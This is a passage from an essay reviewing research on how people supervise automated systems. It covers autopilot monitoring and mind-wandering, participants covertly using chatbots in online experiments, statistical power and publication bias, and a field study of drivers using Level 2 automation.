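People also learn how reliable a machine is as they use it. Someone who has handled *n* cases without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/*n*. After an hour and 60 clean cases, the true rate could still be 5%. After a month and 9,600 clean cases, it is probably below about 0.03%. Under the checking rule, the experienced worker should therefore check much less than the laboratory participant, even if the two are equally conscientious. But a worker who has stopped checking will mistake undetected failures for successes, so the machine may seem more reliable than it is.

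Long sessions also give the mind more time to wander. In studies reviewed by Gouraud and colleagues, estimates of the share of time people spend on unrelated thoughts range from 24% to 60%. Pilots in a simulator had more such thoughts when automation left them nothing to do. For *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian asked 16 volunteers to supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking. Unrelated thoughts rose from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes of a 50-minute session to 47% in the last ten.

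Each volunteer completed one session with an autopilot that chose the wrong side in 40% of cases and another with one that did so in 7%. They trusted the better autopilot more, but their minds did not wander significantly more with it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people stop paying attention because they trust the machine, since the study had 16 people and even the better autopilot failed about every ten minutes.

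Mind-wandering didn't lead to many missed failures. The published detection figures seem to have the conditions swapped, because they imply that people caught about 23 errors in a session that contained five. With the labels corrected, people caught 92% of the better autopilot's errors and 87% of the worse one's. An orange circle marked each obstacle the drone was about to hit, which may have been enough to regain people's attention, so failures without such a cue would be a harder test.

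Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had 12 volunteers judge an autopilot's actions for about 90 minutes. The volunteers responded more slowly after longer waits between interventions. The longest wait was 92 seconds, which is too short to support conclusions about a night shift.

Neither experiment included a manual flying session, so neither shows how much of the decline automation caused. People's minds also wander during long manual tasks. A better design would bring the same participants back for several weeks, randomly assign some sessions to manual work, and schedule failures both early and late.

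### Students, volunteers and professionals

Professionals have training, a reputation to protect and, often, legal duties. People who can't bear watching a screen may also leave such jobs, which would make those who stay better at it than the average student. But experience with a reliable machine gives professionals more reason to relax.

Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in how strongly they reacted to rare targets. This suggests that student experiments can predict whether a change in the failure rate will raise or lower detection. Students and professionals may still detect different numbers of failures, because detection also depends on skill, as it did among the programmers who reviewed an AI agent's code.

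Volunteers may differ from other people with the same job. Gouraud and colleagues recruited theirs from their own employer, a French aerospace research centre, and these volunteers may have been unusually interested in autopilots or unusually willing to help. Dell'Acqua hired working recruiters through the market they normally use. That sample is closer to the relevant workforce, but it still includes only people who chose to accept a one-hour job. The surest way to avoid this problem is to include everyone who does a given job at one workplace and randomly assign their working conditions. Few employers will agree to that if it means more failures are missed.

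### Answers from a chatbot

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) uses the term "LLM pollution" for the involvement of language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. This pollution is especially damaging to experiments on supervision. If a participant asks a second AI whether the first one is right, the researcher may record the participant as careful even though they checked nothing themselves.

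*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how common this is. It compares the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. About 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. 5% of the people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The true rate may be higher, since most of the 408 people also used other AI services, which the researchers could not see.

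Other estimates are higher, partly because they come from tasks with written answers.

- Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, analysed the keystrokes of 928 people in three Prolific studies from 2025. About 9% submitted text that they had apparently not written themselves.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, in surveys from the summer of 2025.
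- In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an estimated 13% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Programs that complete whole surveys without a person seem rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 recruitment companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers couldn't test.

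Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in submissions with higher rewards, which is the most worrying result for experiments on pay. Better-paid studies may differ in other ways, but a bonus for accuracy rewards a correct answer even if it came from an AI. A researcher who raises the bonus to encourage checking may therefore also encourage cheating, and mistake one for the other. Participants risk little by cheating. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned AI and had made a decision about payment, and all 60 were paid.

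Hidden AI use also makes comparisons between groups less accurate. In the experiment where 13% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, the two groups' rates of AI use differed by about 70 percentage points. If AI helps everyone equally, the difference in their results would be only about 70% of AI's actual effect.

Excluding participants for suspicious behavior can make the results less reliable. In that experiment, 31% of the no-AI group left the page during the task, compared with 19% of the AI group. Dropping everyone who left would remove a larger share of the no-AI group, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

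Preventing participants from using AI is safer but imperfect. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an online experiment that asked participants to work in full-screen mode, restricted pasting and tested whether they had read the AI policy. Such safeguards excluded about 30 people from one study and 35 from another. But Xu and Malkin found that blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data. Blocking also can't stop someone from reading a rating off another screen, and about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short answers. For now, a laboratory with an experimenter in the room is more reliable. A chatbot is also little help in the gauge task, where participants have ten seconds to press a key.

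### What small studies can detect

With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*).

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 26 people per group, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.78, close to the 0.80 that Wahn and Schmitz calculated for their own experiments. Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 takes about 64 people per group, and a small one of 0.2 takes nearly 400.

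The problem is worse when each person faces only one failure. If half of one group notices it, 26 people per group would be enough only if about 85% of the other group noticed it. A researcher who expected higher pay to raise detection from 50% to 60% would need almost 400 people per group.

The same arithmetic shows why small studies exaggerate the effects they do find. With 26 people per group, a difference is significant only if the observed *d* is at least about 0.56. If the true effect is 0.3, every significant estimate in the right direction will be at least about 1.9 times the true effect. When journals prefer significant results, readers mostly see these exaggerated estimates.

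Research on rare targets shows signs of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues found larger effects in less precise studies, with the effect growing by about 0.26 for each 0.1 increase in the standard error, a measure of imprecision. They included only published studies, and more than half of the roughly 140 results that qualified lacked the data they needed. The effect of rarity is so large and consistent that publication bias is unlikely to have created it, but the average of 1.80 may well be too high. Effects of pay on checking are much smaller, and far fewer studies have measured them, so a similar bias could account for a larger share of them.

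Measuring many outcomes produces false positives. An experiment with 20 independent measures has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if the treatment does nothing. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 tests of what strengthens or weakens the effects of rarity, and two came out significant, when chance alone would produce about one. One of the two was the role of feedback, which is more credible than the count alone would make it, because they had predicted it and several experiments had found it directly.

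For over a decade, the main evidence for the feedback result was a comparison between two separate studies, one with feedback and one without, which could have differed in other ways. Later researchers varied feedback within a single experiment and found the same result. Wahn and Schmitz's comparison between students with and without puzzles still needs to be repeated within a single experiment.

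### Drivers on their own commute

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) followed 30 people for six to eight weeks as they commuted near Salt Lake City. None of them had used a Level 2 system before. The cars could steer and control their speed, but drivers had to keep watching the road. Cameras recorded the drivers, and staff coded their behaviour from the videos but could not see whether the automation was on.

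On one randomly chosen day each week, drivers had to leave the automation off. On other days they could use it when they felt comfortable, and they did so more than 70% of the time. The researchers could therefore compare automated driving with both required and voluntary manual driving, and the two comparisons gave different results.

| Behaviour | Automation compared with manual driving by choice | Automation compared with days assigned to manual driving |
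|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | More | No significant difference |
| Texting | More | No significant difference |
| All secondary tasks combined | More | No significant difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

Drivers tended to switch the automation off in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks. Those are also bad times to text, and they probably keep people awake. An ordinary observational study compares only driving with the automation on and driving with it off, so the automation would appear to cause behaviour that came from easier road conditions. Cooper and colleagues ask "compared to what?" about claims that automation makes drivers tired.

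Their second comparison isn't perfectly fair either. On days when drivers could choose, automated driving made up about 77% of the coded time, mostly on the easier stretches, while the days assigned to manual driving included both easy and difficult stretches. Comparing whole days with whole days would have kept the full benefit of random assignment. Still, if automation had no effect, fatigue and texting on the assigned manual days should fall between their levels during automated and manual driving on the days with a choice, and they did.

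The study found no significant difference, but with 30 drivers it could easily have missed a moderate increase, and its estimates for fatigue and texting were both higher with automation. The result is evidence against the dramatic rise in distraction that videos of sleeping drivers might suggest, but it can't show that automation is harmless.

Among drivers who received warnings from the car, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks, which looks more like growing complacency. Some drivers treated them as a nuisance and touched the wheel to silence them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that drivers had relaxed their monitoring. However, 29 of the 30 drove cars that issued these warnings when the car detected too little force on the steering wheel, and only one drove a car that tracked whether the driver was looking at the road. The increase may therefore show that people took their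 hands off the wheel, which they can do while watching the road closely.

Texting also increased over the weeks, but it increased both with and without automation, and it had been unusually rare in the first week. Drivers may have got used to the car or stopped thinking about the cameras. A one-hour experiment might have observed drivers only when they were most careful.

The study is closer to real supervision than any of the laboratory experiments, because a missed failure could have injured the driver. But it is a weaker test of how people choose between supervising and earning, because participants received about $300 on average and nothing suggests that they could have earned more by looking away. The researchers also didn't stage any failures, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 33% from the original gauge experiment.
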